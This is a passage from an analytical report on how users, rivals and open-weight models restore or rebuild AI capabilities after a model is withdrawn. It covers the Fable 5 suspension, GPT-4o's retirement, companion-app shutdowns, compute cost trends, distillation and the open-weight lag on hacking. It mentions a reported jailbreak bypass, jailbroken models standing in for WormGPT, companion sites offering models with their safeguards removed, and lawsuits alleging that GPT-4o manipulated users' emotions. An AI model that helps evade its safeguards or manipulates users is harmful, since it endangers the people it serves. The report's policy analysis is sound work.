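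Chinese models had been gaining share for months before the order. Quartz (2026) reports that US companies had sent them more than 30% of their OpenRouter tokens every week since 8 February, up from 4.5% in the first half of 2025. The five Chinese companies in the table had a slightly smaller combined share in the last week of June (65.8%) than in the week of the order (67.6%). GLM gained share while DeepSeek, MiniMax and Tencent lost it, so some usage probably moved from one Chinese model to another.

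GLM-5.2 was also a better replacement for Opus 4.8 than for Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives ratings from a test in which AI agents prepare business documents: 1,587 for Fable 5, 1,356 for Opus 4.8 and 1,266 for GLM-5.2. These are Elo ratings, a system borrowed from chess. On the usual Elo scale, a model rated $d$ points above another wins a direct comparison with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

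Fable 5 would beat GLM-5.2 about 86% of the time, compared with only about 63% for Opus 4.8. Someone who needed Fable 5's full ability had no equally capable model to switch to.

### Better data on customers

OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch between models, and its data leave out companies that buy directly from Anthropic. Ramp, a payments company, records spending by a much broader group of American businesses. According to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.4 percentage points in June to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share was almost flat at 39.5%. Only 5.8% of businesses that spent money on AI used platforms that offer many companies' models, which Ramp treats as a rough proxy for using open-weight and Chinese models. Of the businesses using these platforms, 93.2% also paid Anthropic.

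Anthropic's share then rose to 43.5% in July, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, and 43.8% in August, according to *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. These figures show no sign of customers leaving in large numbers. But a company counts as a customer whether it spends $100 or $1 million, so one that kept its subscription and moved half its work elsewhere would still be counted. The figures also cover only American businesses, and foreign customers had more reason to worry about a second order.

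Spending data suggest that the suspension hurt Anthropic for a few weeks. Hammond (2026) reports in the Financial Times article *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. By July its revenue had reached an annual rate of $65 billion, up from $47 billion in May. Card payments in Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* fit that account. Anthropic received 47.6% of AI spending by Slash's customers in June and 67.9% in July. That sample is noisy, though, and a few large bills can change the result.

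Businesses used Fable 5 little when it came back. In its first month it made up 6% of the tokens they bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of their spending with the company. Ramp blames the price, and the investors and analysts Hammond cites add that older models can handle most business tasks. Anthropic had also limited how much subscribers could use the model before paying extra. Low use is therefore not good evidence that people had switched during the outage. It does suggest that many businesses could manage without Fable 5, so the suspension was an undemanding test of how users cope with losing a model.

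### A quick shutdown with a wide reach

Anthropic cut off every user's access to Fable 5 within hours of receiving the letter. Microsoft could not do that with VibeVoice, or Meta with LLaMA, because other people already had the files. Restoring access to Fable 5 took much longer because Anthropic first had to negotiate with the government and train a new classifier.

The order was fast but imprecise. It was meant to keep foreigners from using the models, but Americans lost access too, including those using Mythos 5 to protect important systems. A provider that could verify nationality might have kept its American customers online, but it would still have had to cut off foreign partners. Gordon reports that institutions in about 15 countries had gained access to Mythos through Anthropic's programme for defenders.

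The financial damage seems to have been modest because the suspension came so early. *Quantitative Analysis* cites the research company Forrester as saying that Fable 5 had been available for only about 72 hours, too short for businesses to build it deeply into their work. Withdrawing a model that thousands of companies had relied on for a year would probably cost much more. Anthropic still warned investors in its share prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and disrupt its business, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

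The benefit is harder to find, because there is no public evidence that anyone had used the reported bypass in an attack. Moussouris says that adversaries carried on with GPT-5.5 and other capable models, which is plausible given how many models could do the same tasks, but she gives no figures. The suspension may have prevented somebody from finding a worse jailbreak before Anthropic had improved its safeguards, but nobody can measure that.

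Fable 5 came back because the government and Anthropic agreed to restore it. The weights never left the company, so nobody else could host a copy, and rivals had little time to build an equally capable model in 18 days. A longer order would have been a harder test of whether capabilities stay unavailable after a model is removed. Even if Anthropic had kept Fable 5 offline for a year, open-weight models would probably have matched it by then, since they usually lag by several months.

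## How does user demand bring a removed service back?

A government decision allowed Fable 5 to return, but users can also bring back a service, or something close to it. They may press the provider to restore it, get around a block, or buy or build a replacement. Which they choose and how well it works depend largely on why they wanted the service.

### GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT twice

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. GPT-4o had been the default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, called the sudden removal a big surprise and reported that many people in a Reddit Q&A with OpenAI's staff were very unhappy about it.

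OpenAI gave way to users and restored GPT-4o about 72 hours after removing it, according to a Gizmodo report quoted in Language Log's *Large Language Pal restored*. Only paying customers got the model back, and Altman said the company would watch how many people used it before deciding how long to keep it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

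On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers needed more time to move their work to a new one and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. The company said it had since improved the personality of its newer models, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez estimates that this could be about 100,000 people.

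Campaigners objected that the 0.1% figure was misleading, because free users could not choose GPT-4o and ChatGPT kept switching everyone else to GPT-5. This is a fair objection to using the figure as a measure of how many people wanted the model, but the true number could be several times higher and still be a small minority. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology publication 量子位, a petition to keep GPT-4o had 23,930 signatures by October 2026. Another petition, which asked OpenAI to release the weights for non-commercial research, had 472. In July, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group also asked for the weights, or at least a promise not to delete them. OpenAI had not responded.

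The same kind of user pressure brought GPT-4o back in August but failed to keep it available in February. In August, OpenAI had taken a very popular model from paying customers without warning. By February, it had given two weeks' notice, and most people had moved on. Keeping GPT-4o had probably also become riskier, since seven lawsuits filed in November 2025 alleged that the model manipulated users' emotions in long conversations. OpenAI did not cite the lawsuits as a reason, so their influence is a guess.

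Wu collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts that made a specific demand, 42% asked OpenAI to restore or keep access. Only 2.3% of posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. People who had switched to another model had little reason to use the hashtag, so the figures describe campaigners rather than all former GPT-4o users. Wu used a language model to classify the posts and has not finished checking its reliability.

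### Replika's erotic role-play

Replika is an app in which customers talk to an AI companion, which some regard as a romantic partner. In February 2023 its developer, Luka, removed erotic role-play. In late March it let only customers who had joined before 1 February switch back to the earlier version. Luka and OpenAI both limited their restorations to existing or paying customers, which probably satisfied many of those complaining.

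*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024) compared Reddit posts and comments from before and after the update. After it, users wrote more about sadness and mental health problems, in terms people normally use about losing a loved one. They also mentioned refunds more often and expressed more anger and disgust towards the company. The researchers think users felt that their companion had lost its identity. Reddit posts can't show how common these reactions were among all customers, and the researchers accept that a before-and-after comparison can't establish the cause.

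Demands for refunds give a company a reason to listen, but they may not help if the company also has to satisfy a regulator. New Chinese rules on humanlike AI, aimed partly at emotional dependence, took effect on 15 July 2026. By that date, ByteDance and Alibaba had shut down the customised characters on their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen (Chen, 2026, *Are we human?*). Users filed nearly a thousand complaints on consumer platforms. A month later, the companies had not responded publicly, according to *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026), which is based on interviews with more than ten users.

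### Getting round Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on Saturday 1 April 2023 because of privacy concerns. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the ban to study how programmers cope when they suddenly lose a tool. They followed 8,193 GitHub users, 1,786 in Italy and the rest in Austria and France, where ChatGPT still worked.

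Their main measure was whether a user published a release, meaning a version of a program that is ready for other people to install. They compared the Monday and Tuesday before the ban with the Monday and Tuesday after it. If $I$ is the share of Italian users who published a release on a given day, and $C$ is the same share in Austria and France, the estimated effect of the ban is

$$(I_{\text{after}}-I_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})$$

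Subtracting the change in the other two countries removes the effect of anything that affected all three, such as the approach of Easter. After this adjustment, the share of users publishing a release on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points among those who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. That is roughly half of their average of about 2.4%. The researchers found no significant effect over the next three working days.

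Kreitmeir and Raschky describe this as a 50% fall in output, which is too strong. These programmers' total activity did not change significantly, and neither did two broader measures of their coding work. Users who listed no organisation showed no effect on any measure. Releases are also rare. Of the roughly 960 Italian users in the sample who listed an organisation, around 23 would normally publish a release each day, and the estimate depends on about a dozen who did not.

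The researchers then looked for signs that people were getting round the ban, using the rest of the European Union for comparison. Italian searches for VPNs rose by 52 points on Google's relative 0-to-100 scale on the first working day, and by an average of 21 points over the week. The number of people using Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the Tor network and harder to block, was just under 10% higher that week. Ordinary Tor use did not change.

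Kreitmeir and Raschky conclude that programmers lost two days finding a way round the ban and then went back to normal. This is plausible, but the search and Tor figures cover everyone in Italy and don't show what people used the tools for. Some programmers may not have needed ChatGPT. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper on the ban, points out that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, was still available in Italy.

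A national block is also easier to get round than most removals because the service still runs elsewhere. A VPN would not have helped users when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 worldwide.

### Rebuilding a companion

A character on a companion app consists mostly of text. Someone writes a description of its personality and way of speaking, and a general-purpose language model reads that description and some of the earlier conversation before each reply. Anyone who still has the text can give it to a different model.

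Many Chinese users tried to recreate their AI companions in July 2026. One woman, who had based her companion on a former boyfriend, paid to export 35,000 chat messages and condensed them into a few thousand characters of core memories. Within days, she had the companion running in another role-playing app. The new version no longer had a sense of time, so he couldn't tell her to go to bed, but she was happy to have him back. A graduate student who had spent 673 days with her companion had less success. Someone else had created the character, so she could not transfer the chats and had to describe his personality from scratch. The new version talked incoherently, and she gave up.

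Doubao's shutdown notice directed users to a separate companion app, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* (2026). Xue Hanlin, a student at Peking University, published a free export tool three days before the deadline. More than 200 people saved his instructions, and dozens wrote to say that their companions were back. 姜 also reports that other users refused to move and posted bad reviews of the replacement app because they thought even a successful transfer would produce somebody else.

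In the United States, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Teenagers asked for alternatives on Reddit, where small developers tried to recruit them. One developer said he was trying to capitalise on the departures, adding, "You'd be stupid not to" (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026, *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy*).

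Another of these developers built his site in three weeks, and it had nearly 400 users and made about $100 a month. A larger site, OpenCharacter, reached 100,000 users and let them connect models with the safeguards removed. Character.AI has millions of users, so these numbers aren't evidence that most of the excluded teenagers moved to these sites. Those who did may be worse off, since many of the new sites check age with only a tickbox and some developers read their users' private chats.

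The effect of removing a particular character from a platform is harder to assess. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism flagged characters based on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein on Character.AI in October 2025, and Gadget Review's *Character.AI Hosts Jeffrey Epstein Island Roleplay RPG Scenarios* reported months later that similar characters were on the platform. It is unclear whether users had recreated deleted characters or Character.AI had never deleted the originals. The platform can reduce the numbers, though. Futurism found that a mass deletion removed many of its once-ubiquitous "Game of Thrones" characters.

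### Attempts to reproduce GPT-4o

GPT-4o's admirers have a harder problem because they miss the model itself. After OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT, the company still offered it to developers through its API, and some users connected their own programs to it. One campaigner was still holding live video conversations with GPT-4o in October 2026.

The API did not offer quite the same model, though. Wu reports that OpenAI removed the version matching ChatGPT's four days after the February retirement, and that the newest fixed version still available dated from November 2024. OpenAI also planned to withdraw the oldest version on 23 October 2026, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o leaves the API.

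Quiroz-Gutierrez describes users who tried to make a lasting copy of GPT-4o by using it, while they still had access, to train versions on their own computers. This is a form of distillation, and it can continue after January with any outputs they have saved. Nobody seems to have tested how close the results come to the original. It may also be hard to know what to copy. Users say the newer models lack GPT-4o's empathy, but a clinical comparison of OpenAI's models found the opposite, judging by its title, *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026).

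In October 2026, about eight months after the retirement, campaigners were still asking for the weights, and there was no sign that anyone outside OpenAI had them. Thousands of people had spent more than a year campaigning for this model, so strong demand isn't enough to bring back a hosted model if the provider refuses.

### How kinds of demand differ

| Kind of demand | What the user wants | Likely response to a removal |
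|---|---|---|
| Casual | Something convenient | Gives up or takes the first easy alternative |
| Commercial | Finished work, or income from selling the service | Switches supplier, gets round the block or reopens |
| Emotional | One particular model or character | Presses the provider, saves chats, tries to rebuild |
| Determined malicious | Any tool that does the job | Tries several routes without attracting attention |

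Small obstacles can stop casual users. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a field experiment in which Chen and Yang gave Chinese internet users tools for getting past censorship. Access alone did not increase their demand for uncensored information. But when China suddenly blocked Instagram, existing users turned to such tools, according to another study Kreitmeir and Raschky cite. A removal may therefore meet less resistance if it comes before people have formed a habit.

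Commercial users care more about results than about a particular model. The Italian programmers were publishing releases at about their usual rate within days, and some developers who lost Fable 5 may have moved to GLM-5.2. People who sell a removed service have a stronger reason to persist. The nudify trade, for example, may bring in up to $36 million a year.

Users who are emotionally attached to a model are the least willing to accept a substitute. In Wu's sample, 28% of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o said nothing else was equivalent. But attachment was only one of the campaign's motives. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of a relationship with the model in 27% of them. Other posts came from people who relied on it for work or objected to losing the choice.

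There is much less evidence about determined malicious users, who have no reason to sign petitions or describe their plans on Reddit. The main difference between them and GPT-4o's admirers is probably that they will use any model that works, such as a jailbroken ChatGPT in place of WormGPT. The failure to recover GPT-4o therefore offers little reassurance about a dangerous capability that several other models have.

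### When stopping most users is enough

Whether a block should target the majority of users or the most determined ones depends on how much of the harm each group causes. Suppose a nudify service has a million casual users who each make two fake images a year, and 1,000 committed users who each make 100. A block that stops 80% of the casual users but only 10% of the committed ones cuts the total from 2.1 million images to 490,000, a fall of 77%, so far fewer people become victims even though most of the committed users carry on.

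The result depends heavily on these invented numbers. If each committed user made 5,000 images instead of 100, the same block would cut the total by only 30%. Such a pattern is possible, since posting on Kiwi Farms was similarly concentrated, but nobody seems to have published equivalent figures for nudify services. Fake nudes of classmates and colleagues suggest that a good deal of the harm comes from people who make only a few images and might not bother if it took more effort.

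The total number of users has almost no bearing on the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose that ten of the million users want to use a model to cause a disaster, and each has a 2% chance of succeeding. The chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. A block that cuts the total number of users by 80% would look very successful in usage figures, but if it stops only two of the ten, the chance of a disaster falls only to about 15%.

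A block could still help by leaving the remaining eight with a worse tool. If the best substitute cuts each person's chance from 2% to 1%, the overall risk falls to about 8%. Determined people are not necessarily skilled, and some may need help that only the removed model gives. The quality of the next-best available model could therefore matter more than the number of people the block stops.

Programmers, companies and security researchers have good reasons to want a capable model back, but if their demand leads the provider to restore it for everyone, people planning attacks get it back too. Restoring it to selected customers first, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5 in June, meets some of the legitimate demand without that risk.

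## How fast can others rebuild a withdrawn capability, and at what cost in computing?

The quality of the next-best model depends on how quickly other developers catch up. Training a model to the same level of capability takes much less computing power each year.

### Why the same capability gets cheaper

Better training methods and data let a model reach a given level of capability with fewer calculations, and newer chips do more calculations per dollar. Developers can also reduce the computing needed by distilling a stronger model.

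Training costs were falling quickly even before the current boom. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard set of photographs cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 3.8-fold fall each year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price, which works out at a 3.2-fold fall each year.

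*Trends in AI* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. But performance per dollar hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of chips.

Progress in methods and data, which Epoch AI calls software progress, is much harder to pin down. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's score $S$ depends on the number of calculations in its training, $F$, as follows:

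$$S=k\ln F+b$$

Here $k$ measures how much extra calculation helps, and $b$ measures the quality of the methods and data. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, a developer can reach the same score with $e^{\Delta b/k}$ times fewer calculations. The researchers estimated $k$ at 0.168 and $\Delta b$ at 0.297, which gives a factor of about 6. But they could estimate $k$ only from three families of Meta's Llama models, which gave factors of 4, 5 and 20. With statistical error included, the factor could be anywhere from 1 to 50.

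Other estimates vary even more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews them and finds error bars that run from 1.1 to 300 times a year. It gives a best guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, but acknowledges that this guess could easily change.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an estimate closer to the computing needed for rebuilding. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. The post tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least computing so far, even if other models reached that level long before. From 2023 to 2025, the necessary computing fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year, depending on the averaging method. The author expects a factor of about 20 for the following year,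 with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. A commenter on the full post thought the result was an overestimate but that the older standard figure of 3 was too low.

### Followers gain access while leaders move ahead

Pilz and his co-authors describe a model's performance $p$ as a function of the dollars $i$ that a developer spends on computing:

$$p=f_a(f_h(i))$$

The function $f_h$ converts dollars into calculations, and $f_a$ converts calculations into performance. Both improve over time, so a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. A given budget also buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

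In one illustration, a large company, a smaller company and an individual each have a fixed budget. The large company is the first to reach a new capability. After more progress, the smaller company can afford it too, and eventually so can the individual. By then, the large company has reached capabilities that the other two can't.

Ho and colleagues estimate that scores at the frontier have risen by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. By their figures, a developer that never increased its computing would gain only about 0.3 points a year from better methods. It would keep reaching the leaders' earlier scores while falling further behind their current ones.

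Withdrawing a model gives a temporary advantage, and its value depends on how people use the time. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their best models to find and fix security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where a strong model might not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped design.

The leaders' advantage also shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling, a level beyond which improvement hardly matters. Fake nudes are probably close to that ceiling, since a better model adds little once the pictures already fool people. Some dangerous tools may never have needed much computing. Training the protein-structure model AlphaFold took about a thousandth as many calculations as training GPT-3.

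### A formula for the delay

Suppose the first developer to reach a capability spent $C$ on training, and the cost of reaching it falls by a factor of $g$ each year. After $t$ years the cost is $C/g^t$. A later developer with a budget of $B$ can afford it when

$$t=\frac{\ln(C/B)}{\ln g}$$

If $C$ is $100 million, roughly the reported cost of training GPT-4, and $B$ is $1 million, the wait is 3.2 years when $g$ is 4.2 and 2 years when $g$ is 10.

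The lower value of $g$ is close to what older estimates imply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses yearly factors of 3 for algorithms and 1.3 for hardware, which multiply to 3.9. With the algorithmic gains alone, a model that needed 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would need about 1,000 two years later. Most current estimates of software progress are higher. The table combines several of them with the 49% yearly improvement in chips.

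| Software progress per year | Combined value of g | Years until $1 million is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 6× | 8.9 | 2.1 |
| 10× | 15 | 1.7 |
| 20× | 30 | 1.4 |
| 50× | 75 | 1.1 |
| 200× | 298 | 0.8 |

If $g$ is 10, Epoch AI's best guess, the wait is about 1.7 years. Epoch AI's 80% interval for $g$ gives waits from about one year to a little over four. MIRI's estimate of 20 shortens the wait to 1.4 years. The wait varies less than the estimates of $g$ because it depends on the logarithm of $g$.

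A small developer may have to wait longer than these estimates. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most measured progress came from a few innovations that help more as training runs grow. In its experiments, replacing an older design called the LSTM with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary computing 6.3-fold in a tiny training run and 26-fold in one 30 times larger. A small developer with a hundredth of the original computing would therefore gain less from such innovations than the companies whose models supplied the data. But the experiments were tiny, and applying their results to real models means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude.

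The formula also covers only the final training run. It leaves out salaries and failed experiments, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai use much more computing for experiments than for final runs. In the other direction, assuming a fixed budget can make the estimate too long. If a developer's budget doubles every year, $g$ effectively doubles too, and the central estimate falls from 1.7 years to 1.4.

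The formula gives no wait for a rival that already has $100 million to spend. Several companies have that much, and some publish their models' weights. A small group that wants a withdrawn capability may never need to rebuild it, because a richer developer will probably release something similar first.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

The capability lag, the time open-weight models take to match the best hosted ones, is therefore a better guide to how long a withdrawn capability will stay unavailable. The lag used to be longer. A 2024 Epoch AI report, cited by Özcan and colleagues, put it at 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

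Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January on its general capability index, slightly more than the lag of about three months it had measured the previous October (*The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Gordon reports that DeepSeek put its own lag at three to six months.

Government testing has concentrated on hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 70 short security tasks and on simulated computer networks. Attacking one of the networks requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. On the networks it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. Open-weight models therefore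 lagged the frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

The US government's testers at CAISI found much the same, judging GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking and similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025. A newer measurement is slightly less favourable to open-weight models. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

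Capabilities take longer to reach home computers. *Open-weight models* reports Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models within a year. That finding is more than a year old, and the largest models have grown a lot since.

### Why the measurements disagree

Estimates of how quickly open models catch up depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models* compared open-weight and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models lagged by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train their models, deliberately or not, to do well on questions that are public. The private tests may therefore be better evidence of how well a model handles new problems.

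Views on how far Chinese AI models trail American ones can differ widely, as they did over Kimi K3, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI announced on 16 July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, and Fable 5 on 12. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in May that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking abilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took Kimi K3 as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink.

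A week after the Kimi K3 announcement, AISI and CAISI published a joint test of the model's hacking ability, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. A model can apparently come close to the frontier on general benchmarks and remain far behind on hacking, the ability that worries governments most.

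SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the gap between leading AI companies and others widens and narrows in cycles. A leading company finds a new approach, such as training models to reason at length, and jumps ahead. Others work out how it was done and close the gap until the next jump. If that is right, someone who withdraws a model just after a jump would gain more time than the average lag suggests.

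### Has an open-weight model caught up with Mythos Preview?

The largest recent jump in AI hacking ability came in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI called it one of the biggest it had seen since testing began in 2023. When AISI published its estimate that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, it warned that the figure did not predict whether they would repeat that jump on the same schedule.

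No published test seems to show that one has matched Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2 did not. It was less capable at hacking than Opus 4.8, and CAISI's full assessment called it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 was well behind too. (Kimi K2.7 had reproduced the disputed findings about Fable 5 in June, but so had many other models.)

GLM-5.3 is the hardest case to judge. Counting back six to seven months from mid-October gives a date between mid-March and mid-April, around when Mythos Preview appeared, so Barry's estimate doesn't settle the matter. Moonshot has since announced a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but says it reduced the model's ability to carry out attacks before releasing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

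An open-weight model can be dangerous without matching Mythos Preview. In October, Epoch AI researchers gave security fixes for the Firefox browser to GLM-5.3 after the developers had published them but before users had received them. For each of six releases, the model turned fixes into a working attack that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of about $1,000. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because an attacker can see from a fix where to look. The result still gives browser makers a reason to deliver fixes faster.

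### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can copy part of a hosted model's ability without its weights by training on the model's answers, which is called distillation. The rival can still train on any answers it saved before the model was withdrawn.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can probably cut the computing a developer needs several-fold for a broad range of abilities, and by more for a narrow one. The evidence is patchy. For example, the open-weight model Olmo 3 outperformed others of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training.

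About 4 billion tokens of output from DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, were enough to distil it, which means training another model on its answers. At Fable 5's price of $50 per million tokens, that many would have cost $200,000. A company could in principle have bought them in the three days before the US order, if Anthropic hadn't noticed. The resulting model might have been worse than one distilled from R1, though, because R1 shows its full reasoning and hosted models often hide theirs.

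In early 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. MiniMax may have collected around 100 billion tokens, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI has similarly accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek. According to Fast Company Middle East, Google also complains of the practice and says one actor sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to work out how it reasoned.

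Detailed public replies from the accused companies are hard to find. The accusers are rivals with an interest in presenting the accused companies' success as copying. A provider can see which accounts sent unusual numbers of prompts, but not what the customers did with the answers. Still, copying is so useful and cheap that it would be surprising if nobody had tried it.

Even if the accusations are true, distillation is unlikely to explain all of the Chinese companies' progress. A model usually needs large-scale trial and error to learn to reason across many kinds of task, so a company still has to build its own system for that training. Providers can also limit their strongest models to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, which leaves rivals fewer answers to copy.

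The formula gives a rough idea of how much distillation matters. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. With $g$ at 15, a tenfold gap in budgets means a delay of about ten months. If distillation reduced the gap to threefold, the delay would be about five months, close to the lags AISI and CAISI measured. The match could easily be a coincidence, since estimates of $g$ are very uncertain and may already include some gains from distillation.

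### Old models can learn new skills

Someone who wants to rebuild a capability may not have to train a model from scratch. An open-weight model can have latent capabilities, which it doesn't show at release but which later training methods can bring out with little computing.

The best-known example is reasoning. Alibaba released its Qwen2.5 models in September 2024, before other developers knew how to train models to work through a problem in long written steps. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which could reason this way, along with Qwen2.5 models it had trained on R1's answers. Epoch AI reports their scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest.

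| Model | Weights used at a time | AIME score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5 trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% |
| Same, smaller | 14 billion | 69.7% |
| Same, smaller | 7 billion | 55.5% |
| Same, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% |

A month later, researchers published a set of only 1,000 worked examples, called s1, that could teach an existing model to reason in this way. This would probably have worked on Meta's largest Llama 3 model, which came out in July 2024. Nobody testing that model at release could have measured what it would be able to do seven months later.

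The smaller Qwen models did much worse than the larger ones, so new methods can't draw the same ability out of every older model. A large model trained with a lot of computing has more room to improve. This makes release-day tests a poor guide to an open-weight model's eventual risk, and suggests that risk assessments should also consider the amount of computing used to train it. A deleted model that survives on private disks may also become more useful over time, even if nobody is working on it when it is deleted.

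### What slows rebuilding down

A developer who knows exactly what to do still has to train the model, which might take three months. Leading developers keep improving their own models in the meantime.

Chips are the main constraint on anyone trying to match the frontier. American export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy, although some smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services. Building a very large data centre takes about two years. Epoch AI therefore thinks the gap between American and Chinese models is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years.

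Leading companies have also become more secretive. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost nothing about those of GPT-4 four years later. Unpublished methods still spread when employees change jobs or other researchers work them out. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. Just knowing that something is possible probably helps a great deal, and other developers keep that knowledge after a model is withdrawn.

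Good data may be harder to copy than methods. Epoch AI thinks better data, including text written by other models, accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on such data. A newcomer can avoid some of that expense by distilling a stronger model, but only if it has access to that model or to its saved answers.

### Training a model and running it

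Running a published model on a single task can be very cheap. AISI gave each model it tested up to 100 million tokens per attempt to break into a simulated network. At the developers' list prices, an attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. V4-Pro didn't get as far into the network, but about 70 attempts with it cost the same as one with Opus.

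Running the largest models privately is harder. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would take 2.8 terabytes, about four times as much as DeepSeek-R1-0528 and far more than a home computer's memory can hold. Most people would have to rent access from a company that runs the model, and that company can close their accounts. A criminal group with enough money could rent the machines and run the model itself.

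The cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability is also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked prices for open-weight models, which many companies can compete to offer. After adjusting for cheaper hardware, it found that efficiency improved about threefold a year, according to a summary in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

A newcomer that rebuilt a popular model might still struggle to find enough chips to serve millions of people. According to Epoch AI, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing. This shortage could keep a withdrawn capability from returning as a cheap mass service for some time, but it would do much less to stop a few people who need the model for one attack.

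## Can a capability be deleted from inside a model?

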